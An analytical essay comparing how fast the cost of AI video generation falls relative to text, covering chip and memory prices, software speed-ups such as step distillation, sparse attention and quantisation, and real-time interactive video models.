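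Other specialised chips could help video. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that running agents efficiently will take several kinds of chip, because the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic varies widely between tasks. One of its examples is Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts. That work, like video diffusion, needs mostly arithmetic, so a chip that can do a lot of arithmetic but has cheaper memory should suit video as well.

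### What could slow the trend

Epoch AI's price data end in 2025, just before memory became much more expensive. Epoch AI reports that AI chips used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) produced that year, and that demand outgrew supply so far that prices spiked in early 2026. Prices rose even though the total memory speed of the AI chips shipped since 2022 had been growing 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI also found that memory and packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, limited AI chip production in 2025, rather than the supply of processors. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) likewise bases its forecast of chip production up to 2027 on expected HBM shipments.

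Memory is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Its share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI analysis that the website traeai reposted. The processor accounts for about 13%. If the price of memory doubled and nothing else changed, the components of an average chip would cost 63% more. Companies that build chips for their own use would bear most of that increase. Nvidia could absorb some of it because its prices are much higher than its component costs, but it has little reason to while customers are waiting for chips.

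Expensive memory raises the cost of both text and video as long as they run on the same chips. A video service pays for all the HBM on an H100 but needs little of the speed that makes HBM expensive, so video companies have more reason than text companies to want chips with cheaper memory.

People who rent chips may not see the savings even if chips keep improving, because owners can charge more when computing is scarce, whatever the chips are generating. Epoch AI considers a shortage likely if current trends continue, especially for agents with long contexts. It expects the price of access to the best models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones.

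Physics limits how far chips can improve in the long run. The speed of a single processor core grew by 52% a year in the 1980s but only about 3% a year by 2018, according to figures from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson that Peake cites. AI chips avoided this slowdown by specialising in matrix multiplication and using numbers with fewer bits. Neither method can keep producing gains forever. A number can't have less than one bit, for example.

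Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that chips using the present type of transistor could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as those of the time. They based this on the least energy that a chip must spend on switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leakage. If efficiency doubled every three years, reaching that limit would take about 23 years. The limit applies to energy per operation, so software that makes a clip with fewer operations could save more energy.

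## What better software does for each modality

A new generation of chips roughly doubles the speed of video generation. In the year to November 2026, three research teams made the same video model, Wan2.1-14B, between 119 and 273 times faster by changing only the software. The model normally makes 100 forward passes for a five-second clip, and most of the gain comes from cutting those to three, a reduction that can't be repeated. Text has had no comparable speedup, but the price of a given level of ability has been falling for years as smaller models catch up with larger ones.

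### Fewer denoising steps

*Step distillation* trains a copy of a diffusion model to reach a similar result in far fewer denoising steps. *Sparse Attention for Visual Generation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an early method in which the copy learns to make in one step the change that the original makes in two. Developers can then train another copy from the first to halve the number of steps again, so six rounds reduce 64 steps to one.

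Newer methods skip the repeated halving. In consistency training, the copy learns to jump ahead along the path the original model takes from noise to clip. Distribution matching ignores that path and trains the copy to produce the same kind of finished clip as the original. Guidance distillation removes the second pass in each step. Combined with a cut from 50 steps to three, this takes the total from 100 passes to 3, a 33-fold reduction.

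The extra training can be short. *JetDiffusion* (Wu, Min and colleagues, 2026) needed 200 updates for the last stage with the 14-billion-parameter model, after two preparatory stages of 500 updates each.

The main drawback is a loss of variety. Distribution matching penalises the copy for making clips that the original would be unlikely to make, but hardly penalises it for leaving out some that the original would make. The copy may therefore produce only a few safe versions of each prompt.

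Image and music generators also use step distillation. Qwen-Image, for example, has an eight-step version. Step distillation therefore narrows the gap in computing between text models and all diffusion models, but does little to narrow the gap between image and video models.

### Fewer comparisons between tokens

*Sparse attention* skips most comparisons between tokens, because most contribute almost nothing to the result. It helps video most, since attention makes up 69% of the computation in Wan2.1-14B at 720p but only 18% in Qwen-Image. Even removing attention entirely would speed up Qwen-Image by a factor of 1.2 at most.

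It is hard to find the important comparisons without first making all of them. Wu and colleagues divide a clip's 76,800 tokens into 300 blocks of 256 neighbouring tokens and average each block. Comparing the averages takes 90,000 comparisons, instead of 5.9 billion for the individual tokens. The model then compares the individual tokens in each block only with those in the 30 best-matching blocks. For the other 90% of blocks, it uses a rough summary based on the averages.

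A faster attention step speeds up only part of the work. *Sparse Attention for Visual Generation* gives the overall gain as

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a ÷ r + overhead)**

where *a* is attention's share of the original running time, *r* is how many times faster attention becomes, and *overhead* is the extra time spent choosing comparisons, as a share of the original time. On the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card from Nvidia, Wu and colleagues measured 562 milliseconds for attention in one layer. Over 40 layers that is 22.5 of the 32.6 seconds for a whole pass, or 69%, exactly the share of the arithmetic. Their method made attention 28.5 times faster. Without overhead, the formula gives an overall speed-up of 3.0, and even infinitely fast attention would give only 3.2.

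Sparse attention also works without retraining, but the gains are smaller. *HyperVAttention* (Lee, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) cut the time to generate a clip with the HunyuanVideo model from 27 minutes to just under 13. *DFSAttn* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) skipped 80% of the comparisons in the same model and also made it 2.1 times as fast.

The gains are modest partly because chips calculate attention in rectangular tiles, and a tile with one useful comparison takes as long as one full of them. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the method needed 39.7% of all comparisons, but the chip had to make 50.4%.

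Skipping too many comparisons damages the video in a way that ordinary training doesn't repair. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparkDiffusion*, trained versions of a Wan model that skipped between 80% and 97% of the comparisons. At 80% and 90%, the clips stayed close to the original model's. At 95% and 97%, structure broke down and images flickered, although the training error kept falling. Training for 40 times as long as usual didn't help.

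To find the cause, the researchers ran the original model for five of the 50 denoising steps. Using it for the five noisiest steps removed most of the error, while using it for the five least noisy steps changed almost nothing. Most of the damage therefore happens early, while the layout of the scene is forming. Ordinary training measures error at each step separately, so it doesn't account for how a small early error grows. Step distillation can measure error in the finished clip, and it recovered most of the lost quality.

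### Numbers with fewer bits

*Quantisation* rounds a model's numbers so that they take up fewer bits. A 16-bit number can have about 65,000 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. To reduce the rounding error, the software stores a separate scale for each small block of numbers. Video models can then use the faster low-precision arithmetic of recent chips.

In JetDiffusion, switching the layers outside attention from 16 to 4 bits made the whole process 2.2 times faster. When Wu and colleagues trained a small model directly with 4-bit numbers, it scored 81.67 on VBench, an automatic test of video quality, compared to 82.33 with 8-bit numbers. Adding a preparatory stage, in which each rounded layer learns to reproduce the output of the unrounded one, raised the 4-bit score to 82.49. A second stage, which gets the model used to three steps and sparse attention, raised it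 to 82.72. Training therefore seems able to correct for the rounding errors.

### Reusing results and shrinking the latent

Neighbouring denoising steps are often so similar that software can reuse part of the previous result. TeaCache, one of the methods in *Sparse Attention for Visual Generation*, estimates how far the output has drifted since the last full calculation and recalculates only when the drift passes a threshold. Wan's developers sped up Wan by a factor of 1.62 by reusing results. A higher threshold saves more time but causes more errors.

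Reuse works because 50 small steps resemble each other. The three large steps left after step distillation differ much more, so there is little to reuse, and the gains from the two methods can't simply be multiplied.

An autoencoder that compresses more strongly reduces the number of tokens instead. If Wan's autoencoder shrank each side of the frame by a factor of 16 rather than 8, a 720p clip would have 18,900 tokens instead of 75,600. The parameter term would fall by a factor of 4 and the attention term by a factor of 16, so each pass would need 8.3 times less computation. If 90% of the comparisons had already been removed, computation would fall by a further factor of 4.6. Some fine detail is lost because the autoencoder has to restore it from a smaller latent, and developers must retrain the generator to work with the new latent. The approach works in LTX-Video, which used only 3.7 Wh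 for a five-second clip.

### Two hundred times faster

*TurboDiffusion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, December 2025) combined step distillation, 90% sparse attention and 8-bit numbers. On one RTX 5090, this cut the time to generate a five-second 720p clip with Wan2.1-14B from 4,767 seconds to 24, a factor of 199. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 480p, the time fell from 184 seconds to 1.9, a factor of 97.

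For the large model, making 3 passes instead of 100 accounts for a factor of 33 in the 199-fold speedup, which leaves a factor of 6 per pass. According to the formula for video, skipping 90% of the comparisons reduces the arithmetic in each pass by a factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of 2.3 must come from 8-bit arithmetic and better code.

SparkDiffusion followed in September 2026 and JetDiffusion in November. All the times below are for generating a clip of about five seconds with Wan2.1-14B at 720p or slightly higher.

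| System | Chip | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboDiffusion | RTX 5090 | 4,767 s | 24 s | 199 |
| SparkDiffusion | RTX 5090 | 4,769 s | 18 s | 265 |
| SparkDiffusion | H100 | 1,757 s | 8.0 s | 220 |
| JetDiffusion | RTX 5090 | 3,177 s | 11.6 s | 273 |
| JetDiffusion | GB300 | 489 s | 4.1 s | 119 |

SparkDiffusion skips 97% of the comparisons. Going from 90% to 97% cuts the remaining attention work by more than two-thirds, but it made generating the clip only 1.3 times faster, because attention was already a small part of the total.

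For JetDiffusion, Wu and colleagues added the changes one at a time:

| Change | Time per clip on the RTX 5090 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps with guidance | 3,177 s | |
| No guidance | 1,591 s | 2.0 |
| Three passes instead of 50 | 100 s | 15.9 |
| Sparse attention with 4-bit numbers | 34.7 s | 2.9 |
| 4-bit numbers in the other layers | 15.6 s | 2.2 |
| Smaller decoder | 11.6 s | 1.3 |

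The researchers measured only the last two times. They estimated the others by timing versions of the model with fewer layers and scaling up the results, because the 16-bit model doesn't fit into the card's 32 gigabytes of memory.

At first, everything outside denoising, including the decoder, took about 5 of the 3,177 seconds. Once generating the clip took only 15.6 seconds, the same work made up almost a third of the time, so replacing the decoder was worthwhile.

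The gain on the GB300 is less than half as large. Sparse 4-bit attention was 8 times faster there than the best ordinary attention code, compared with 28.5 times on the RTX 5090. Ordinary code already runs very fast on the GB300, so better software has less time to save. Averaging, rounding and rearranging the tokens also took 45% of the remaining attention time on the GB300, compared with 10% on the RTX 5090. Even so, the GB300 made the clip in 4.1 seconds, which is less than the 4.8 seconds it takes to play at 16 frames per second.

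### How much of the speed-up is real

The size of these speed-ups depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues used 4,769 seconds for the original model on the RTX 5090, almost the same as the TurboDiffusion team. Wu and colleagues measured 3,260 seconds of denoising for a slightly larger clip on the same card, even though they had to keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory. So about a third of the original time was due to slow code rather than to the model.

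Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also timed TurboDiffusion with three steps, though they recommend four for the best quality, and their times leave out encoding the prompt and decoding the clip. In Wu and colleagues' tests, TurboDiffusion took 33.7 seconds from start to finish with three steps, including 8.8 seconds for each step. With a fourth step it would take about 42 seconds, which would make it 75 times faster, rather than 199 times faster, than their 3,177-second baseline.

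The correction is larger for the small model. Wu and colleagues measured 2.75 seconds for the work outside denoising on a somewhat smaller 480p clip. Adding that to both of TurboDiffusion's times gives about 187 and 4.7 seconds, which reduces the speed-up from 97-fold to 40-fold. SparkDiffusion's times also leave out this work, but JetDiffusion's include it.

A commercial service is unlikely to start from 100 passes with unoptimised code, so it could gain even less from these methods. A 75-fold speed-up would still save more than several generations of chip improvements.

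### Are the clips as good?

The TurboDiffusion paper supports its claim of comparable quality only with sample frames. The later papers use VBench, which scores videos on 16 criteria, such as smooth motion and whether the right objects appear. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the original 14-billion-parameter model scored 81.82, TurboDiffusion 81.57 and JetDiffusion 84.06.

JetDiffusion skips most of the original model's work, so it would be strange if it made better videos, and its higher scores are not good evidence that it does. Part of its lead comes from movement, where it scored 76 and the original scored 42, but users don't always want more movement. The small JetDiffusion model, at 82.72, also outscored the large original. Rewriting the prompts as longer descriptions raised the small original model's score from 79.72 to 84.36, a bigger change than any difference between these methods.

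Human judgments are better evidence. Wu and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips, counting ties as half a vote. JetDiffusion got 49% of the vote against the slower original model, so viewers rated the two about equally. It got 67.5% against TurboDiffusion, so viewers preferred JetDiffusion's clips overall.

Some losses do show up on VBench-2.0, a newer test that also covers physics and common sense. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the original scored 60.2 overall, while SparkDiffusion at 97% and TurboDiffusion both scored about 58. Scores fell most in common sense, from 64 to between 59 and 60, and in physics, from 63 to 59.

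Liu and colleagues also measured variety by generating five clips for each of 1,000 prompts and using two video-recognition models to measure how much the five differed. TurboDiffusion's clips differed 38% less than the original model's by one measure and 50% less by the other. SparkDiffusion's differed 30% and 44% less. SparkDiffusion lost less variety because it uses consistency training for the first, noisiest step, where the layout forms, and distribution matching only for the other two steps.

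If someone generates ten clips to keep the best one, and the clips are more alike, the best is less likely to be much better than the rest. This cancels part of the saving.

### A gain that video can have only once

Using fewer passes, less attention and lower-precision arithmetic could together make TurboDiffusion at most about 7 times faster. A diffusion model needs at least one pass, so cutting the current three could save at most a factor of 3. With 90% of its comparisons gone, attention makes up 18% of the arithmetic, so removing the rest would help by a factor of 1.2. Going from 8 to 4 bits could at best double the speed, if the chip does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast. JetDiffusion has already achieved part of that 7-fold gain. Another 200-fold gain would have to come from other changes, such as fewer tokens or smaller models.

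Comparing TurboDiffusion with JetDiffusion gives a better idea of the pace since then. Wu and colleagues ran both with three steps, the same decoder and the same clip size. TurboDiffusion took 27.3 seconds and JetDiffusion took 11.6, a 2.4-fold speedup in eleven months, and JetDiffusion also had the higher VBench score. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and part of the speedup came from 4-bit arithmetic, but the comparison suggests that software progress on video has slowed to a much more ordinary rate.

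### How text gets cheaper

A text model can't drop passes in the same way, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *Speculative decoding* is the nearest equivalent. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, just as it reads a prompt. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. If the small model drafts *k* tokens and each has a probability *p* of passing, the average yield is

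**tokens per pass = (1 − pᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − p)**

If the large model has an 80% chance of accepting each of four drafted tokens, it produces an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. With the right acceptance rule, output quality stays the same. But the large model has to process five tokens to produce those 3.4, so the arithmetic per output token rises by about half. The method helps when the chip would otherwise be waiting for data, but helps much less when a service already runs large batches.

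Quantisation helps text generation mainly by saving memory. At 4 bits, Qwen 3 32B's parameters take up 16 gigabytes instead of 64. On an H100, that leaves 64 gigabytes for key-value caches instead of 16, so the chip can serve about four times as many users at once.

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic by using only some of their parameters for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, an 18-fold reduction compared with using all of them. A conventional model of equal ability would probably have fewer than 671 billion parameters, which would make the actual saving less than 18-fold.

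The mixture-of-experts approach doesn't suit every size of model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that, among open models, mixture-of-experts models were the cheapest at high scores on a science test, while conventional ones were cheaper at low scores. They caution that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

The other big source of savings is using a smaller model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that developers can have a leading model write out its reasoning and train a smaller one to imitate that reasoning. They can also train a small model for longer than its size would normally justify. According to an estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 10 to 100 times as much training computation can make inference about 10 times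 cheaper. The extra training is worthwhile for a model with millions of users.

Newer models also reach the same result with fewer tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months.

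### How fast the price of ability is falling

Estimates of the fall in text prices range from about 10% a year to a factor of 13, mostly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same model | price per token of an unchanged model | 1.1 times |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | price per token at equal ability | 2.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software only | open models at an equal score, without the effect of better chips | about 3 times |
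| Gundlach and colleagues, all causes | cheapest models at an equal score | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 times |

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), this is six times as fast as the fall in the cost of computing in general.

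Individual examples can show much faster declines. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats one from Epoch AI. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at about 30 cents per question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. The price fell about 80-fold a year, which is extreme even by Roodman's figures.

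Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on the market, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of software, they looked at open models, which have thin profit margins because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in chip prices. The remaining decline was a factor of about 3 a year, though the uncertainty is large. For GPQA Diamond, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives 3.2, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8.

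How fast the price falls also depends on the level of ability. In the same data, the price of reaching the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, and the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A new ability starts out very expensive and gets cheaper quickly until most of the easy savings have been made.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used posted prices for 3,208 models and found a much slower fall. A likely reason is that Zhu's index follows the whole market, while Roodman looks for the cheapest model at each score. Zhu's result also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the quality-adjusted rate by two thirds.

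Leaked test questions make all these estimates less reliable, and so does the way small models behave outside tests. Epoch AI warns that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle in other work. It also expects a minimum size below which no amount of training produces a capable agent.

### Which modality gains faster?

The 199-fold video speed-up isn't comparable to the 13-fold yearly fall in text prices. The video figure compares the same clip from nearly the same model before and after one set of changes, so it measures a single jump rather than a yearly rate. The text figure covers any model that reaches the required score, and it includes the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. When the model is held fixed, as it nearly is in the video comparison, text prices have changed by only 10% a year. A video figure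 comparable to the 13-fold one would have to include gains from better small models, but nobody seems to have published such a series.

The fairest available comparison uses the software-only rate for text. Wan2.1 came out in early 2025, about 20 months before JetDiffusion. Over that period, text software would have improved about 6-fold at a factor of 3 a year, or 24-fold at the top of the uncertainty range. Video improved at least 75-fold, even after the corrections to TurboDiffusion's figure. This comparison understates video's relative gain, because the text rate includes gains from better small models and the video figure doesn't. So for people who use these open tools, the gap between video and text has almost certainly narrowed.

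Better software has sharply cut the energy needed to generate video. SparkDiffusion takes 8 seconds to denoise a clip on an H100, whose power limit is about 700 watts, so denoising uses at most 5,600 joules. Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh, or 1.3 million joules, for the same kind of clip with the original code. That was 7,000 times the energy of an average text answer in a full batch. With SparkDiffusion, a clip takes about 30 times as much energy as that text answer, and only slightly more than a science answer with reasoning.

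It is much less clear whether video will keep gaining faster than text. Video's most recent yearly gain, about 2.4-fold, is below the estimated 3-fold gain for text, but both figures are uncertain enough that either gain could be the larger one.

### Where the savings go

Cheaper generation may not lower bills. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that using a resource more efficiently tends to increase total consumption, because people find more uses for it.

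Longer, sharper and smoother video can use up much of the gain from better software. Going from five seconds to 15, from 720p to 1080p and from 16 frames per second to 24 produces almost ten times as many tokens. Even if the model skips 90% of the comparisons between tokens, the larger clip takes about 25 times as much arithmetic, which reduces a 199-fold gain to 8-fold. Adding sound takes very little computation by comparison.

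The same thing has already happened to text. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

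## Doubling times and what becomes feasible

How soon AI video becomes cheap depends only on how fast its cost falls, but how soon it becomes as cheap as text depends on how much faster its cost falls than the cost of text.

### Two formulas

If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every *T* years, a fixed job becomes *R* times cheaper in

**years = T × log₂ R**

where log₂ R is the number of doublings needed to reach *R*. Chips double in speed per dollar about every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI. At that rate a 100-fold fall in cost takes 6.6 doublings, or 11 years, and a 1,000-fold fall takes ten doublings, or 17 years.

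For the gap, suppose a video costs *R* times as much as a text answer. Each year video gets cheaper by a factor *a* and text by a factor *b*. After *t* years the ratio is R × (b ÷ a)ᵗ, which reaches 1 after

**years = ln R ÷ (ln a − ln b)**

Suppose video costs 1,000 times as much to generate as text, and its cost falls 5-fold each year while the cost of text falls 3-fold. The gap closes in ln 1,000 ÷ (ln 5 − ln 3), or 13.5 years. If the cost of video falls only 4-fold each year, it takes 24 years. If both costs fall at the same rate, the gap never closes, and if the cost of text falls faster, the gap widens. The latest software gains are roughly 2.4-fold a year for video and 3-fold for text. If they continued, the gap would double about every three years.

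A shared improvement, such as a chip that speeds up both equally, cancels out of this formula because it adds the same amount to ln *a* and ln *b*. A one-time saving instead divides *R*. A 75-fold speed-up for video alone would shrink the 1,000-fold gap to 13-fold, and at the hypothetical rates the gap would then close in five years instead of 13.5.

After 13.5 years at those rates, text would be almost 3 million times cheaper than today and video almost 3 billion times cheaper, so the ratio between their costs may matter little by then. Either rate is unlikely to last that long, but video would become affordable for nearly every purpose well before it cost as little as text.

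### Playback speed as a threshold

Video can be generated live once a computer produces it as fast as a viewer watches it. Most computing costs fall gradually, with no similar point at which something suddenly becomes possible. *WBench* (2026), a set of tests for interactive video models, measures generation speed as seconds of computing per second of video. A value below 1 means generation is faster than playback.

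The table applies this measure to a five-second 720p clip generated by Wan2.1-14B on one RTX 5090 graphics card. The last column shows how long it would take for chip progress alone to make generating the clip as fast as playing it, for the same money.

| Software | Seconds to generate | Times too slow | Years of chip progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,767 | 953 | 17 |
| TurboDiffusion | 24 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
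| JetDiffusion | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

TurboDiffusion, the software from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues that uses fewer denoising steps and less computation for each, gave a speedup equal to 13 years of chip progress. Generating a clip still takes 33.7 seconds in total, including the work outside denoising. At the same rate of chip progress, it would take another 4.7 years for generation to be as fast as playback. The smaller Wan model is already that fast at 480p, where the whole job takes about 4.7 seconds, just under the clip's playing time.

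These waiting times are rough estimates. The 1.7-year doubling time is an average for data-centre chips, and graphics cards may improve at a different rate. The starting point also depends on the chip and the code. *Helios* (2026), which presents a model for long videos, reports that the original Wan2.1-14B takes roughly 50 minutes to generate five seconds of video on an A100, which is 600 times slower than real time.

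Longer clips reach the threshold later. If computing grows with the square of a clip's length, doubling the length quadruples the computing, which takes two doublings, or 3.4 years of chip progress, to offset. But the clip also plays for twice as long, so generation falls only one doubling further behind playback speed.

Doubling the length of a five-second 720p clip from Wan2.1-14B takes 3.4 times as much computing, rather than the four times it would take if computing grew with the square of length. Chips need three years, or 1.8 doublings, to improve by that much. Generating a whole minute at once takes about 103 times as much computing as generating five seconds, which equals 11 years of chip progress. If computing grew only in proportion to length, the increase would equal six years of progress.

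*Running a 20B Video Diffusion Transformer on Consumer Hardware* (2026) gives measured times for MiniMax H3, a recent open video model, on Apple's M5 Pro chip. A 73-frame clip took 640 seconds and a 362-frame clip took 4,838 seconds, so about 5 times as many frames took 7.6 times as long. If one part of the time is proportional to length and the rest to length squared, the squared part made up 13% of the total for the shorter clip and 43% for the longer one.

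The longer clip plays for 15 seconds, so the chip was 320 times too slow to render it at playback speed, which is 14 years away. Rendering used little energy, though. The chip's graphics processor drew about 31 watts, which comes to 42 Wh for the whole clip. Someone who can leave a computer running overnight can already make clips this way.

A model that generates video in short pieces with a rolling window needs the same amount of computing for each second of video, so the video's length doesn't affect whether the model can keep up with playback.

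### Frames per second and response time

Video that people only watch has to be generated as fast as it plays, but a game or video call also has to respond quickly to the user. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that takes one second to generate 30 frames as a single batch. It makes 30 frames per second, but the user waits a full second to see the effect of a key press. Studies cited in the paper found that people start to notice delays at about 50 to 60 milliseconds, so the researchers aimed for less than 50.

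They first measured where the time goes in Causal Forcing++, the fastest comparable model they found. It has 1.3 billion parameters and generates one latent frame, or four ordinary frames, at a time. On one B200 it takes 272 milliseconds to do this:

| Stage | Causal Forcing++ | FastFrames |
|---|---|---|
| Update the key-value cache | 42 ms | 2 ms |
| Two denoising steps | 83 ms | 33 ms |
| Decode into pixels | 147 ms | 1 ms |
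| Total | 272 ms | 36 ms |

Denoising takes nearly all the time in ordinary video generation, but less than a third here. The decoder has only 73 million parameters, but it applies them at about 1.6 million positions in the four frames. Chou and colleagues replaced the decoder with a network that does almost all its work on the small latent grid and enlarges the result in one final step. A small network also replaces the cache update, which was a complete extra pass through the model.

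At 16 frames per second, four frames play in 250 milliseconds. Causal Forcing++ takes slightly longer than that to generate them on a B200, and FastFrames generates them seven times faster than they play. The two had almost the same score on the VBench quality test. The slower decoder still scored higher on some other automatic measures, particularly those that predict what viewers like.

The larger FastFrames model has 14 billion parameters and a delay of 158 milliseconds on one B200, which is fast enough for playback but too slow to feel immediate. Spreading the work over eight B200s cuts the delay to 45 milliseconds. That is 3.5 times the speed for eight times the chips, so each frame takes more than twice as much computing. Buying more chips achieves a given delay sooner than waiting for faster ones, but less efficiently.

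To find out whether the shorter delay matters to people, the researchers applied their changes to LingBot, a model in which users steer a camera through a generated scene. Their version had a delay of 52 milliseconds on eight B200s, compared with 842 milliseconds for the fastest official version, which uses two B200s. Participants had 30 seconds to steer towards a target picture. They found the faster version more responsive in 72% of 74 trials. They thought it more suitable for games in 49% of trials, and thought the official version more suitable in 22%. But they got no closer to the target with the faster version, at least in this simple task.

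### What interactive models can do, and on what hardware

In 2024, before these systems, GameNGen generated an imitation of the game *Doom* in real time, at 20 frames per second on one of Google's TPU chips. The newer systems generate far more varied scenes, and some run on hardware people have at home.

*Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs playable games on one RTX 5090 at 864 × 480. An ordinary game engine keeps track of the rules, the players' health and the position of every object, and draws the scene as plain boxes and cylinders. A video model with 5 billion parameters then turns these shapes into the finished picture. The model doesn't have to keep a record of what is behind the player, because the engine does so with almost no computation. However, the researchers had to train a separate model for each game, using 1,712 hours of paired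 recordings in total.

Strong compression helps as well. Each latent frame has 405 tokens, a quarter as many as Wan2.1 would need for the same picture. The other gains came from a series of changes, each added to the ones before:

| Change | Frames per second | Delay after a key press |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, four denoising steps | 4.5 | 1,110 ms |
| Smaller decoder | 6.5 | 867 ms |
| Faster position calculation, stored prompt | 15.4 | 551 ms |
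| 8-bit parameters, chip instructions sent in one batch | 24.2 | 466 ms |
| One denoising step | 51.2 | 376 ms |
| Input and output overlap with calculation | 57.7 | 367 ms |
| Several operations merged into one | 65.8 | 121 ms |
| Faster cache and attention | 83.4 | 112 ms |

A small gain in speed can make a large difference if it crosses a threshold. Merging operations made the model only 14% faster, from 57.7 to 65.8 frames per second, but cut the delay by two thirds. The likely reason is that the game runs at 60 frames per second, so frames piled up in a queue until the model was fast enough to keep up.

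The paper's sample videos use two denoising steps, which is slower than the fastest setting, at about 57 frames per second. Zhang, Qian and colleagues also list delays of 0.5 to 10 seconds for four rival systems, but the comparison is uneven. They measured their own delay directly but calculated most of the others from published processing times, and three of the four rivals make frames about 2.5 times as large.

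*ABot-World-0* (2026) also presents a 5-billion-parameter model for the RTX 5090, which works without a game engine. It generates 1280 × 704 video in groups of 12 frames and takes 1.2 seconds to respond to a key press. It needs 4-bit numbers to reach its advertised speed of 16 frames per second, and the 8-bit version, which its developers prefer for quality, reaches about 13. They show sessions lasting hours and even days in which the scene stays recognisable. On a memory test, however, the model scored 0.50, compared with 0.61 for Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which runs at 720p and 24 frames per second.

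| System | Chips | Frame size | Frames per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFrames, 1.3 billion parameters | one B200 | 832 × 480 | 111 | 36 ms |
| FastFrames, 14 billion parameters | eight B200s | 832 × 480 | 89 | 45 ms |
| Matrix-Game 4.0, one step | one RTX 5090 | 864 × 480 | 83 | 112 ms |
| ABot-World-0, 4-bit | one RTX 5090 | 1280 × 704 | 16 | 1.2 s |

(The frame rates for FastFrames are calculated from its four frames per response.) None of these systems produces a large picture on a home chip with a delay too short to notice. If delay fell in proportion to chip speed, Matrix-Game would need two years of chip progress to cut its delay from 112 to 50 milliseconds, and ABot-World-0 would need eight. Generating fewer frames at a time would shorten ABot-World-0's delay sooner, but would also lower its frame rate somewhat.

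Other claims of real-time video also depend on the hardware. *Helios* notes that some systems described as real-time need eight chips, and that Krea's 14-billion-parameter model drops from 11 frames per second on a B200 to 6.7 on an H100. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) reports that the game model WHAM-RT reaches 17 frames per second. Its predecessor took minutes to generate a few frames. WHAM-RT is more than 79 times faster, with some loss of quality.

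### Live video can't be shared

Demand for computing could rise steeply once live video works. In *Vidu S1*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a model for talking characters that users direct by voice. It runs on several RTX 5090s and generates 960 × 540 video at 42 frames per second. They argue that computing for live video grows with the number of users, because each user needs a separate stream. A recorded clip needs generating only once, however many people watch it. If people watch equal amounts of both, and a recorded clip has more than 100 viewers on average, more than 100 times as much live video has to be generated.

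The company behind Vidu sells live video, and the paper gives no evidence that people want as much of it as recorded video. But the point about sharing holds at any level of demand. If a million people used the large FastFrames model at once, each with eight B200s to keep the delay at 45 milliseconds, they would need eight million B200s. That is about as much computing power as 18 million H100s, or nearly all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. With a delay of 158 milliseconds, each person would need only one B200. Systems like Matrix-Game avoid the problem by running on a card the player already owns.

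### The longest useful training run

Steady progress also limits how long it makes sense to train a model. A run that starts later can use better chips and methods, but it has less time before the planned release. Suppose the effective computing power available to a developer grows at a continuous rate *g*. For a fixed release date, a run of length *L* has to start *L* years earlier, when that power was lower by a factor of e^(−gL). The total computation is then proportional to

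**L × e^(−gL)**

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. In a longer run, the extra months add less than the developer loses by starting with older chips and methods.

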